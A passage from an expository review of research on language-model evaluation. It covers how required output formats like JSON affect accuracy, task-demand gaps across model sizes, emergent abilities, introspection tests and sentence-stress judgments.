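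JSON mode usually scored lowest on these tasks, while converting a prose answer to the required format afterwards barely lowered scores. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in prose and 49.3% when the prompt specified the JSON fields. Only 0.13% of its JSON replies were unreadable, so nearly all of the drop came from wrong answers. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell further, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON replies were unreadable, so bad syntax may explain much of the drop.

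One cause was the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason. Because a model generates text in order, the written reasoning came too late to affect the answer. On classification tasks, where a model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode did about as well as prose and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was markedly better at choosing among 49 diseases in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented some errors.

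Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the prompts were unequal. For one set of JSON-mode results on the last-letter task, the prompt told Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without saying what the tool was, mentioning JSON or naming any fields. A well-informed person could not have known what to write. Kurt reran the three tasks on the same model with prompts that showed the required structure:

| Task | Free-form | Structured |
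|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt concluded that structure improves performance, but the gain of four percentage points on the last-letter test amounts to only six of its 150 questions, so the safer conclusion is that structure did no harm. Kurt also rescored one set of Tam and colleagues' recorded prose replies to the last-letter task. The share counted as correct was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, and 61% with a more tolerant set of patterns. The strict pattern had rejected replies such as "e-S-S-E" for "ESSE".

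Kurt works for .txt, a company that makes software for structured generation, so an independent check was useful. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced the Llama results and then tested GPT-4o-mini with carefully matched prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same in prose and JSON on GSM8K and last letters, but on shuffled objects it scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% with constrained decoding. When three worked examples were added to both prompts, the gap widened to 92.7% in prose and 65.9% with constrained decoding. Unequal prompts therefore explain much of the original result for Llama 3 8B, but requiring structured output can still lower accuracy when the prompts are matched.

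### The request costs more than the decoder

Lee and colleagues ran a larger study of six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, which are available only through their companies' services. They used three tests, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and four formats, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

The open models provided 144 comparisons between structured and free-form answers, half of which used constrained decoding. Accuracy was significantly lower with the structure in 72 comparisons and significantly higher in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses, so this is strong evidence that requiring the structure reduced accuracy.

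To find out why required formats lower accuracy, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched constrained decoding, which blocks output that would break the format, on or off. Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when the prompt asked for the format without constrained decoding. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and constrained decoding lowered it by 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy, which counts correct answers even in invalid replies, was 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for the format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding was added. A perfect decoder could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

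The one large exception was GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. Its score on MATH-500 fell by 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML, but by 59.4 points when constrained decoding enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a remark about proceeding by algebra, instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

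Asking for a format may lower accuracy because models cut their working short. In about 110,000 pairs of replies, the structured one was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. These results fit this explanation, but they show only a correlation. Some answers would have changed anyway, because each model answered each question once, with random sampling.

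When the prompt asked for a format, three of the four closed models improved on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a model can write in a required structure without reasoning any worse.

About a third of the average tax that Lee and colleagues first measured on MATH-500 came from their scoring program, which extracted each answer and compared it with the key. The program rejected "10%" where the key had "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the key had "3,5,7". Such rejections were more common in structured replies. When another language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, it accepted 10.5% of Markdown replies that the program had failed, compared with 3.3% of free-form ones. This rescoring reduced the average tax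 from 10.1 points to 6.6.

### A prose prompt as long as the JSON prompt

A prompt that asks for JSON is usually longer and more demanding than one that asks for an answer, and either difference could lower the score. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated them with three prompts for 100 of the hardest problems in a competition-mathematics collection. A short prompt told the model to think step by step. A JSON prompt of 1,774 characters required fields for restating the problem, listing known values, planning, solving and checking. A detailed prose prompt of 1,280 characters asked for the same things under ordinary headings. These are average scores over three runs:

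| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 8.0 points to the extra instructions (88.7 − 80.7) and another 28.2 to the JSON (80.7 − 52.5), or 36.2 in total. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with the mathematics, and that only a model with spare capacity can do both.

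A simpler explanation for most of Haiku's loss is that its replies were cut off. Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% did, and the score rose to 84.0%. The longer limit thus recovered (84.0 − 52.5) / (88.7 − 52.5) = 87% of the loss, leaving 4.7 points. The prose control matched the content of the instructions but not the length of the replies, so the 28.2 points include the effect of replies being cut off.

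GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's explanation. None of its JSON replies reached the token limit, and allowing four times as many tokens raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

The evidence that the JSON format doesn't hurt Sonnet is weaker than it looks in the table. Sonnet scored 93% with the long JSON prompt in the original batch, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Its scores with the other prompts were stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. That may be right, but a drop that occurs only with the long JSON prompt is hard to distinguish from one caused by the format itself.

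### Why the two papers disagree about Haiku

Lee and colleagues found that answering in JSON did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's mathematics scores, while Fan found a loss of 36 points. Their tests differed in three important ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the reply | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Required fields | Reasoning and answer | A long nested form |
| Problems | MATH-500, mixed difficulty | Hardest level only |

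In Fan's other experiments, Haiku scored 90.3% on the same hard problems with a JSON prompt that had only a reasoning field and an answer field, compared with 86.0% for the short prose prompt in that batch. Adding a list of steps to the JSON lowered the score to 86.0%, and the full form lowered it to 55.3%. Haiku could solve hard problems in simple JSON, so difficulty alone can't explain the disagreement. Most of the loss came from combining the long form with the low limit, since relaxing either one nearly removed it.

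Difficulty still contributes, because harder problems need more working and leave less room for the form. Haiku's working was also unusually long, with a median of 665 tokens on 77 problems that both models solved in prose, compared with 94 for Sonnet.

Fan also challenges the idea that requiring JSON doesn't affect the strongest closed models, using Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 problems from a mathematics competition, its score fell from 96.2% in prose to 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was a 4-point loss on GPQA. Combining the two tests gave a significant result, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the data, and the result was no longer significant when a third test was added. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that requiring JSON slightly lowers Opus's scores.

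### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the structure interferes with the working, a model should do better when it finishes the working first. Fan tested this with a prompt that told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then put the solution into JSON. The share of the loss that this recovers is

Recovery = (delayed − simultaneous) / (prose − simultaneous)

Haiku scored 89.0% in prose, 54.3% when it reasoned inside the JSON form, and 82.0% when it reasoned first and produced the JSON afterwards. The delay therefore recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost by reasoning inside the form. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6%, 37.4% and 56.7% in the same three conditions, a recovery of 87%. GPT-4o scored 53.0%, 42.0% and 58.3%, a recovery of 148%. Its delayed version beat ordinary prose, perhaps because the two-phase prompt encouraged more careful work. The recovery measure doesn't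 apply to Sonnet, which lost no accuracy inside the form.

These percentages probably exaggerate the value of delay, because the delayed prompt also used a much shorter form, with a restatement, a list of steps and an answer. Haiku had scored 86.0% on a form of similar size without any delay. For Haiku, then, shortening the form may have done all the work. GPT-4o-mini had scored only 47.1% on that form, so delay does seem to have helped it. (Fan ran these experiments in separate batches, which makes small differences between them unreliable.)

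Lee and colleagues' version is a cleaner test, because the required structure was the same with and without the delay. The model answered freely in one call and reformatted its answer in a second. Compared with doing both at once, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. But some models scored higher after reformatting than in their free-form answers. Qwen3 8B, for example, gained about 7 points on GPQA over its free-form score of 40.6%. The second call must therefore have done more than copy the answer into fields. It may have let the model correct its answer or supply a missing one.

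Letting the model think before a single structured reply helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to avoid an extra call, in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token that starts constrained decoding.

### A study that found almost no effect

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They compared prose with JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks. Every prompt asked for the same two parts, reasoning and an answer, which avoids the unequal prompts that Kurt had criticised. They repeated each comparison with five versions of the instructions, which told the model to act as a standard expert, a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist, and pooled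 the results.

Yuan and colleagues counted each of 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats) twice, at a strict and a lenient threshold of statistical significance, which gives the total of 48. The five exceptions come from only three of the 24 comparisons. YAML raised the last-letter score from 94.0% to 97.7%, JSON lowered the score for tracking objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML lowered the score for predicting whether code would compile from 83.1% to 79.1%.

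The lack of a significant effect also doesn't show that there is no effect. On one task with just 40 questions, the score rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the change was not significant. On several others, GPT-4o already scored above 94%, so it had little room to improve, and tasks this easy are unlikely to reveal a loss. The study is good evidence that a simple two-field structure seldom does much harm to a capable model on tasks that are easy for it. That is compatible with Fan's results, in which the harm came from using the long form on hard problems and no format significantly changed any model's score on GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues also found effects more often in small models, in 7 of 24 cases, while OpenAI's o3, which generates reasoning before it answers, was consistently unaffected.

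### Whether knowledge or reasoning suffers

A model that solves a problem in prose but fails it in JSON has the same weights both times, so the required format can't have removed what it knows. But the format could be making facts harder to recall, or it could be disrupting the model's reasoning. If it mainly disrupts reasoning, it should lower accuracy less on tests that depend more on knowledge.

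Lee and colleagues' results seem to fit. Among the open models, 41 of 48 comparisons on MATH-500 were significant, but only 7 of 48 were on GPQA, the science test. But GPQA has only 198 questions and MATH-500 has 500, so the same loss is less likely to reach significance on GPQA. The average losses on the two tests were closer than these counts suggest. Without thinking, Qwen3 32B lost about 6 points on GPQA and 7 on MATH-500, and Nemotron 3 Nano lost about 8 and 6. SmolLM3 3B gained on GPQA, but its free-form score was 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA questions require reasoning as well as knowledge, so even a clear result would be hard to interpret.

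On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the effect of JSON varied by subject. Fan found that Haiku gained 15 points in law with JSON and lost 13 in physics. The JSON form for this test included a field for analysing each option, which may suit legal questions, whereas a physics problem often needs one continuous derivation. This suggests that the effect depends on whether the fields match the reasoning required. However, each subject had only 100 questions and one run. GPT-4o-mini also lost 19.3 points over the three subjects tested, so JSON still hurt a weaker model on knowledge-heavy questions.

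Fan also read the replies to 81 mathematics problems that models had solved in prose but failed with the long form. The model had skipped steps in 30, made an arithmetic error in 22, chosen a wrong approach in 21, and answered too early in six. The other two replies were nonsense. Fan's classification had no category for a forgotten fact, but skipped steps and arithmetic errors are mostly failures to work through the problem correctly. The evidence so far suggests that required formats mainly impair reasoning, but none of these studies made the direct comparison by testing recall of simple facts in JSON.

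Format can still affect answers that need almost no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models gave one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree", first in prose and then in a data format like JSON. In the data format, answers shifted slightly towards the most common choice, which for trees was oak. The average surprisal of an answer, a measure of how unusual it was, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The change was individually significant for only six of the 44 models. The result shows that asking for a data format can change the content of an answer as well as its layout. It does not show a loss of knowledge, because these requests have no right answer.

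### Answers too long to write

Sometimes the required answer is very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested this and three other puzzles on models that think before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to give a complete list of moves in a fixed format, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Around that point the models also began to think less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper concluded that these models had not developed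 problem-solving abilities that generalise.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so the list for n disks needs about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). That is 40,950 tokens for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, and the limit was 64,000. A longer list is also more likely to contain an error. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.9999 has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. In one replication, a model stopped its list early and wrote that the pattern continues.

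Lawsen then asked for the answer in a different form, a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Another objection was that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, it is impossible to get everyone across under the rules, so a model that correctly said this would have been scored as failing.

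In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed those river crossings and every Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They defended their main result by pointing out that models begin to fail at seven or eight disks. A solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and Lawsen concedes that models collapse well before reaching it. Lawsen's explanation is that models misjudge how much they can write and stop early. But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, whereas with eight disks the first illegal or impossible move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

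A constant rate of small slips doesn't explain this either. If half of all attempts went wrong by move 40, only about 58% would get through the 31 moves that five disks require without a slip, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five. Making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token did not prevent the collapse.

The program Lawsen asked for is good evidence that the models knew the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that it is a textbook program, probably in the training data, and that writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. When they put the procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Both results make sense if the models knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't reliably carry out the steps themselves.

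The length of the answer doesn't explain the failures on smaller river-crossing puzzles. With three pairs of people, the puzzle has an 11-move solution that fits in a few lines, but most of the models already failed at that size. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the training data may have included few examples.

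## Which models lose most from demanding tests

Answering in JSON usually hurt weaker models' performance more than stronger models'. Hu and Frank tested whether the same is true of other task demands. The idea came from research showing that younger children can fail a test with extra demands that older children pass. The demand gap is the difference in performance between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same ability. If models are similar to children, this gap should be widest in the least capable models. Alternatively, a weak model might do badly on both tests because it lacks the ability, in which case reducing the demands would not help it.

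### Four abilities, each tested in two ways

Hu and Frank used 13 base models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Ability | Material | Low-demand test | High-demand test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Grids of digits with the last entry missing | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Write the missing digits |
| Reflective reasoning | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Write the answer |
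| Word prediction | Passages whose last word depends on the whole text | Probability of the true last word | Probability of the same word after a question about what comes next |
| Grammar | Minimal pairs | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Ask which sentence is more grammatical |

In one of the digit grids, the first row is 593, 892, 197, the second is 847, 143, 542, and the third is 122, 527 and a blank. Every row has the same three first digits and the same three last digits in some order, and the middle digit doesn't change within a row, so the blank should be 823. In one of the puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer.

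For the two kinds of reasoning, the model read the same problem in both tests. In the production test it wrote an answer, and in the forced choice the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to set answers. Production is more demanding because the model can write any text, not just one of the set answers. A model that gives the right answer, "$1.50", a probability of 2% and the wrong one, "$3", 1% passes the forced choice, but it will nearly always write something else. Forced choice isn't always easier, though. Hu and Frank mention a study in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because its designers had made the wrong options hard to reject.

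### Where the gap narrowed

To test the effect of size, Hu and Frank fitted a regression that in simplified form looks like this:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × size + c × method + d × size × method

Here "method" is 0 for the low-demand test and 1 for the high-demand one. b measures how much scores on the low-demand test improve with model size, and d measures how much faster or slower scores on the high-demand test improve. A positive d means the gap narrows as models grow. The regression let all four numbers vary between model families. For word prediction, the log probability of the true last word replaced the log odds.

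The gap narrowed significantly for analogical reasoning (z = 2.63, p = 0.009), word prediction (t = 7.65, p = 0.005) and, only just, grammar (z = 2.00, p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. In the reflective reasoning test, the larger models gave the tempting answers much more probability than the right ones, so they did no better overall than the small models. The small models gave slightly more probability to the right answer than to the tempting one, but much more to odd answers that were neither. They may have been too weak to favor the tempting answers, so it would be strange to treat this result as a sign of hidden reflective ability.

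The five Pythia models also departed from the pattern, with a gap that stayed about the same at every size. Their training data came to 207 billion tokens, compared with 2 to 6 trillion for the other families that disclosed a figure, and Hu and Frank suspect that this smaller amount explains the flat gap. On grammar, the gap was also flat for the two OLMo models. Neither Pythia nor OLMo did much better than chance when asked which sentence was more grammatical, and the gap can't narrow until the score on the prompted test starts to rise.

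Hu and Frank then looked at training time, using ten saved copies of OLMo 7B from different points in its training. They did this only for analogical reasoning and word prediction, because even the finished model did badly on the demanding versions of the other two tests. The probability the model gave the right last word soon levelled off when they measured it directly, but kept rising when they measured it after a question. In the digit grids, accuracy at first rose faster in the forced choice than in production. Training time had a significant effect on the gap for both abilities. This is only one model, but its size and design never changed, so they can't explain why its abilities showed up earlier on the low-demand tests.

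### The choice of scale

Whether a gap narrows can depend on how one measures it. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the log odds are

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

At 50% the log odds are zero. They rise without limit as p approaches 100% and fall without limit as it approaches 0%. Suppose that a small model scores 80% on the low-demand test and 60% on the high-demand one, while a large model scores 99% and 95%. (All the numbers in this table are invented.)

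| Model | Low-demand test | High-demand test | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 60% | 20 | 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 |
| Large | 99% | 95% | 4 | 4.60 − 2.94 = 1.65 |

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, but it has grown in log odds. The large model loses few right answers on the demanding test, but its errors become five times as common, while the small model's become only twice as common. Points measure how many right answers a test hides, but there is a reason to prefer log odds for measuring how strongly a demand affects a model, whatever its starting score. Hu and Frank used log odds, so their result isn't just due to large models scoring close to 100%.

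Log odds can also mislead at the other end of the scale, where guessing matters. If a model knows 60% of the answers, writes every answer it knows, and guesses between two options when it doesn't know, it scores 60% in production and 60 + 20 = 80% in the forced choice, the same as the small model in the table. A similar model that knows only 2% of the answers scores 2% and 51%. The gap in log odds is 3.93 for this model and 0.98 for the first, although both write every answer they know. On the reflective puzzles, the gap for the smallest Pythia model was infinite, which happens when one of the scores is exactly 0% or 100%, and Hu and Frank left it off their graph.

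So the results for analogical reasoning could partly reflect a weak model's correct guesses in a forced choice. The results for the other two abilities are better evidence, because guessing gives 50% with either method in the grammar tests, and word prediction doesn't involve choosing between options. The grammar result was barely significant, so word prediction is the clearest case of a demand that affects small models more.

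### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the steady improvement of the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

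If demanding tests hide more of what small models know, the size at which an ability seems to appear depends on the test. Suppose three models of increasing size know 40%, 60% and 80% of the answers, and cope with the test's instructions and format 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. If knowing an answer and coping with the test are independent, and the models don't guess, they score 2%, 30% and 76%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the largest model knows only twice as many answers as the smallest.

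The scoring rule can produce a similar effect without any change in the test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, considered answers that count only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

accuracy ≈ p^L

When an answer is five tokens long, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 scores 3%. The score rises to 17% at a probability of 0.7, 59% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.98. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a late jump in accuracy.

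Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they rescored the same replies by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

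Berti and colleagues are not convinced, partly because counting wrong tokens may be a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. They also point out that one of the smooth-looking graphs has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Other researchers have found jumps that remain under a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, rose sharply once a model's prediction error in training fell below a threshold. This held whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability given to the right choice, or the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices.

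However, a smoother score does not remove a task demand, because a model with poor symbol binding (matching answers to their letters) will also give the right letter a low probability. The jump on MMLU could be real and still come partly from better handling of the format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' practice experiments suggested.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found more evidence of this. They erased part of what a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had learned by resetting its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions, and repeated this 80 times with different random seeds. When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0% because the models did not give valid answers. At 10%, some runs still scored near 0%, while the rest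 scored 25% or above. Above 20%, all the runs scored about 25% or more. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, all the runs reached that level when practice questions made up only 10%.

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that moves from 0% to 25% has learned to answer in the right form but may not have recovered any knowledge. The split between the groups also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule did not create it. Zhao and colleagues argue that the chance of a training run succeeding changes gradually with model size. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a graph of their results will jump wherever it passes from a failed run to a successful one. The models tested were partly reset rather than trained from the beginning, so the results show that a sudden rise on MMLU can come from the format, but not that every such rise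 does.

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the scoring rule explains only some reported cases of sudden ability, because sharp changes also occur in models' internal states during a single training run. Hu and Frank also don't claim that small models have every ability. But anyone who says that an ability first appears at 70 billion parameters should give smaller models the least demanding test available, and should expect the threshold to fall.

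### Larger models catch up and move ahead

If large models cope well with the demands of a prompt, the gap between their accuracy on string probabilities and on prompts should close, and in some newer models it has reversed. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs. They compared string probabilities with the answers to eight prompts, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with string probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more did slightly better when prompted.

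Nearly all of the change came from the prompts, because string probabilities were about equally accurate at every model size. In Song and colleagues' regression, a model ten times as large gained about 0.5 in log odds on the prompted test relative to the direct one. That would raise a score of 85% to about 90%.

Some small models have also scored higher when prompted than when measured directly, but the reason may have little to do with ability. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho tested whether models take "The movie is good" to mean that it is not excellent. Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters did very badly when measured directly, but several scored close to 100% when asked to choose between "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent".

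Those high scores are suspect. People draw this kind of inference more readily for some words than for others, usually taking "some" to mean "not all" but less often taking "warm" to mean "not hot". Most of the near-perfect Qwen2 results showed no such variation across the 60 word pairs. In the prompts that Cho describes, the expected answer was also always option 1, so a model that preferred "1" to "2" regardless of the sentences would have scored 100%. Song and colleagues guarded against this by presenting every pair in both orders. The direct measurement may have scored the models too low, because it compared a sentence containing "not" with one that didn't, and the extra word usually lowers a string's probability.

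### Whether a model consults its own probabilities

A large model that judges sentences well might do so by drawing on the same knowledge that determines its string probabilities. The prompt would then be another way of reading those probabilities. Song and colleagues call this introspection, and they designed a test for it:

1. For each minimal pair, measure how strongly model A favours the grammatical sentence, using differences in log probability as Hu and Levy did. Do this once for the sentences themselves (A's direct preference) and once for the options in a prompt, averaged over both orders (A's prompted preference).
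2. Correlate A's prompted preferences with A's direct preferences.
3. Correlate A's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of another model, B.
4. Check whether the first correlation exceeds the second by more than the difference between A and B would explain.

The last step matters because A is always more similar to itself than to any other model. If A and B learned from different text, A's answers may fit A's probabilities better even if A has no special access to those probabilities. The best comparison is therefore with a nearly identical model. The OLMo family includes some, since its developers trained several copies of the same model on the same text in a different order.

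The first reason to doubt introspection was that the prompted and direct methods often disagreed. Both were accurate, but their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the main test, the researchers used the 294 pairs on which the models and methods disagreed most. Even within one model, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Among the OLMo models, the correlation averaged about 0.14 across different models. It was only 0.01 lower when a model was compared with itself instead of a related model, and the difference was not significant.

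One model's prompted preferences matched another's probabilities somewhat better when the two models were alike, so the prompts did measure something about language. But once the researchers accounted for similarity, they found no additional advantage for a model predicting itself. They got the same result with a simpler task, choosing which of two words continues a text, using material that ranged from Wikipedia sentences to random strings of words. The result also held when they looked only at the largest models.

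Near twins are of limited use for this test. Suppose that A's answers come from its own probabilities, but with so much unrelated noise that the two correlate at only 0.15. If A's probabilities correlate with its twin's at 0.95, A's answers should correlate with the twin's probabilities at about 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.14, a difference too small to detect. (The 0.95 is invented, but the real twins were so alike that the researchers found no significant difference between a model's match with its twin and its match with itself.) Introspection should be easier to detect against less similar models, but it did not appear there either. After the adjustment for similarity, A's answers fitted the probabilities of other models in its family slightly better than they fitted its own.

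That is fairly good evidence against introspection in these models, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result can't rule it out in others. *Looking Inward* (2024) reached a more positive conclusion, finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. But they could not predict features of their longer replies, had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them, and did no better on other tests of self-knowledge. Song and colleagues gave their models no such training, and suggest that the earlier result may also reflect differences between the models compared.

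### Sentence stress

If a prompt and a string probability draw on different knowledge, a model could do much better on either one than on the other. Pasternak found large differences in a test of sentence stress. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend, and nothing else to anyone. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Both are good English, so a model has to use the context to tell which one fits.

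Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, covering six uses of stress, and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, boldface and italics. The 17 models were all instruction-tuned and came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. Pasternak gave each model three kinds of test. The first compared the probabilities of the two sentences as replies to the context. The second, a forced choice, presented both sentences and required the model to pick the better one. The third presented one sentence at a time and required a yes-or-no answer on whether it was acceptable. The forced choice and the yes-or-no question each had two wordings.

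String probabilities beat chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller ones they also clearly beat the prompts, as Hu and Frank would predict. Forced choice improved with model size. It did significantly better than string probabilities in 5 of the 34 combinations of model and wording. Four of those were in Gemma 4 models, where it led by a wide margin. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% with one wording and 91.7% with the other. The next best result in the study, 91.3% for Qwen3.5 27B, also came from forced choice. The yes-or-no question was generally less successful.

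The larger models scored far higher with the context than without it, so they were not just choosing the more usual place for stress. When Pasternak removed the context, they still scored slightly above chance, perhaps because people stress a noun more often than a word like "the". Larger models did not always do better. Two models that use only some of their parameters for each token did worse than smaller related models that use all of theirs.

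Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put a word in boldface or capitals unless something earlier in the text leads them to. When a researcher measures the probability of a sentence with such a marker, the result partly reflects how unusual the marker is. In a forced choice, the marker is already in the text the model reads, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have written it. The model also sees both sentences together, which makes it clearer what the question is about.

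This explanation has a gap, because both sentences in a pair contain the marker. If the marker were equally improbable on every word, its effect would cancel out. It can distort the comparison only if it is more improbable on one word than on the other for reasons unrelated to the context. That is plausible, since models have presumably seen some kinds of word in boldface more often than others, but the study did not measure it.

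If unusual markers are the problem, even stranger ones should lower string-probability scores more than forced-choice scores. Pasternak tested this prediction in a second experiment with ten markers generated from random punctuation, so that one sentence read "Lucy only `$:#swam#:$` yesterday". Scores generally fell, but string probabilities remained above chance for every model, which suggests that the models had learned something about stress that doesn't depend on a particular way of writing it.

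String probabilities fell further than forced choice in nearly every model. Forced choice now did significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations, up from 5. String probabilities may have fallen further partly because they had started higher in many models, while small models already guessing in the forced choice had little to lose. But in a regression that controlled for each model's score with the ordinary markers, forced choice still lost less (p < 0.001). It also lost less in four of the five combinations where it had started ahead. The prediction therefore held up well, though only for one feature of language. Pasternak suggests testing other things that models seldom write, such as grammatical nonsense, non-standard dialects and obvious falsehoods.

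An experimenter who relied on string probabilities would therefore underestimate what Gemma 4 31B has learned about stress. Hu and Levy warn that prompts can underestimate what a model knows, but string probabilities can too when the material is something a model would seldom write.

### Comprehension and production

Pasternak considers two ways to interpret the results if Song and colleagues are right that models don't introspect. In one, a model judges sentences by applying what it has read about grammar, just as it can apply what it has read about bread recipes or chess openings. This knowledge is separate from the ability it uses to write. String probabilities would then be the true measure of linguistic competence, and a score of 95.3% on a prompted test would be irrelevant.

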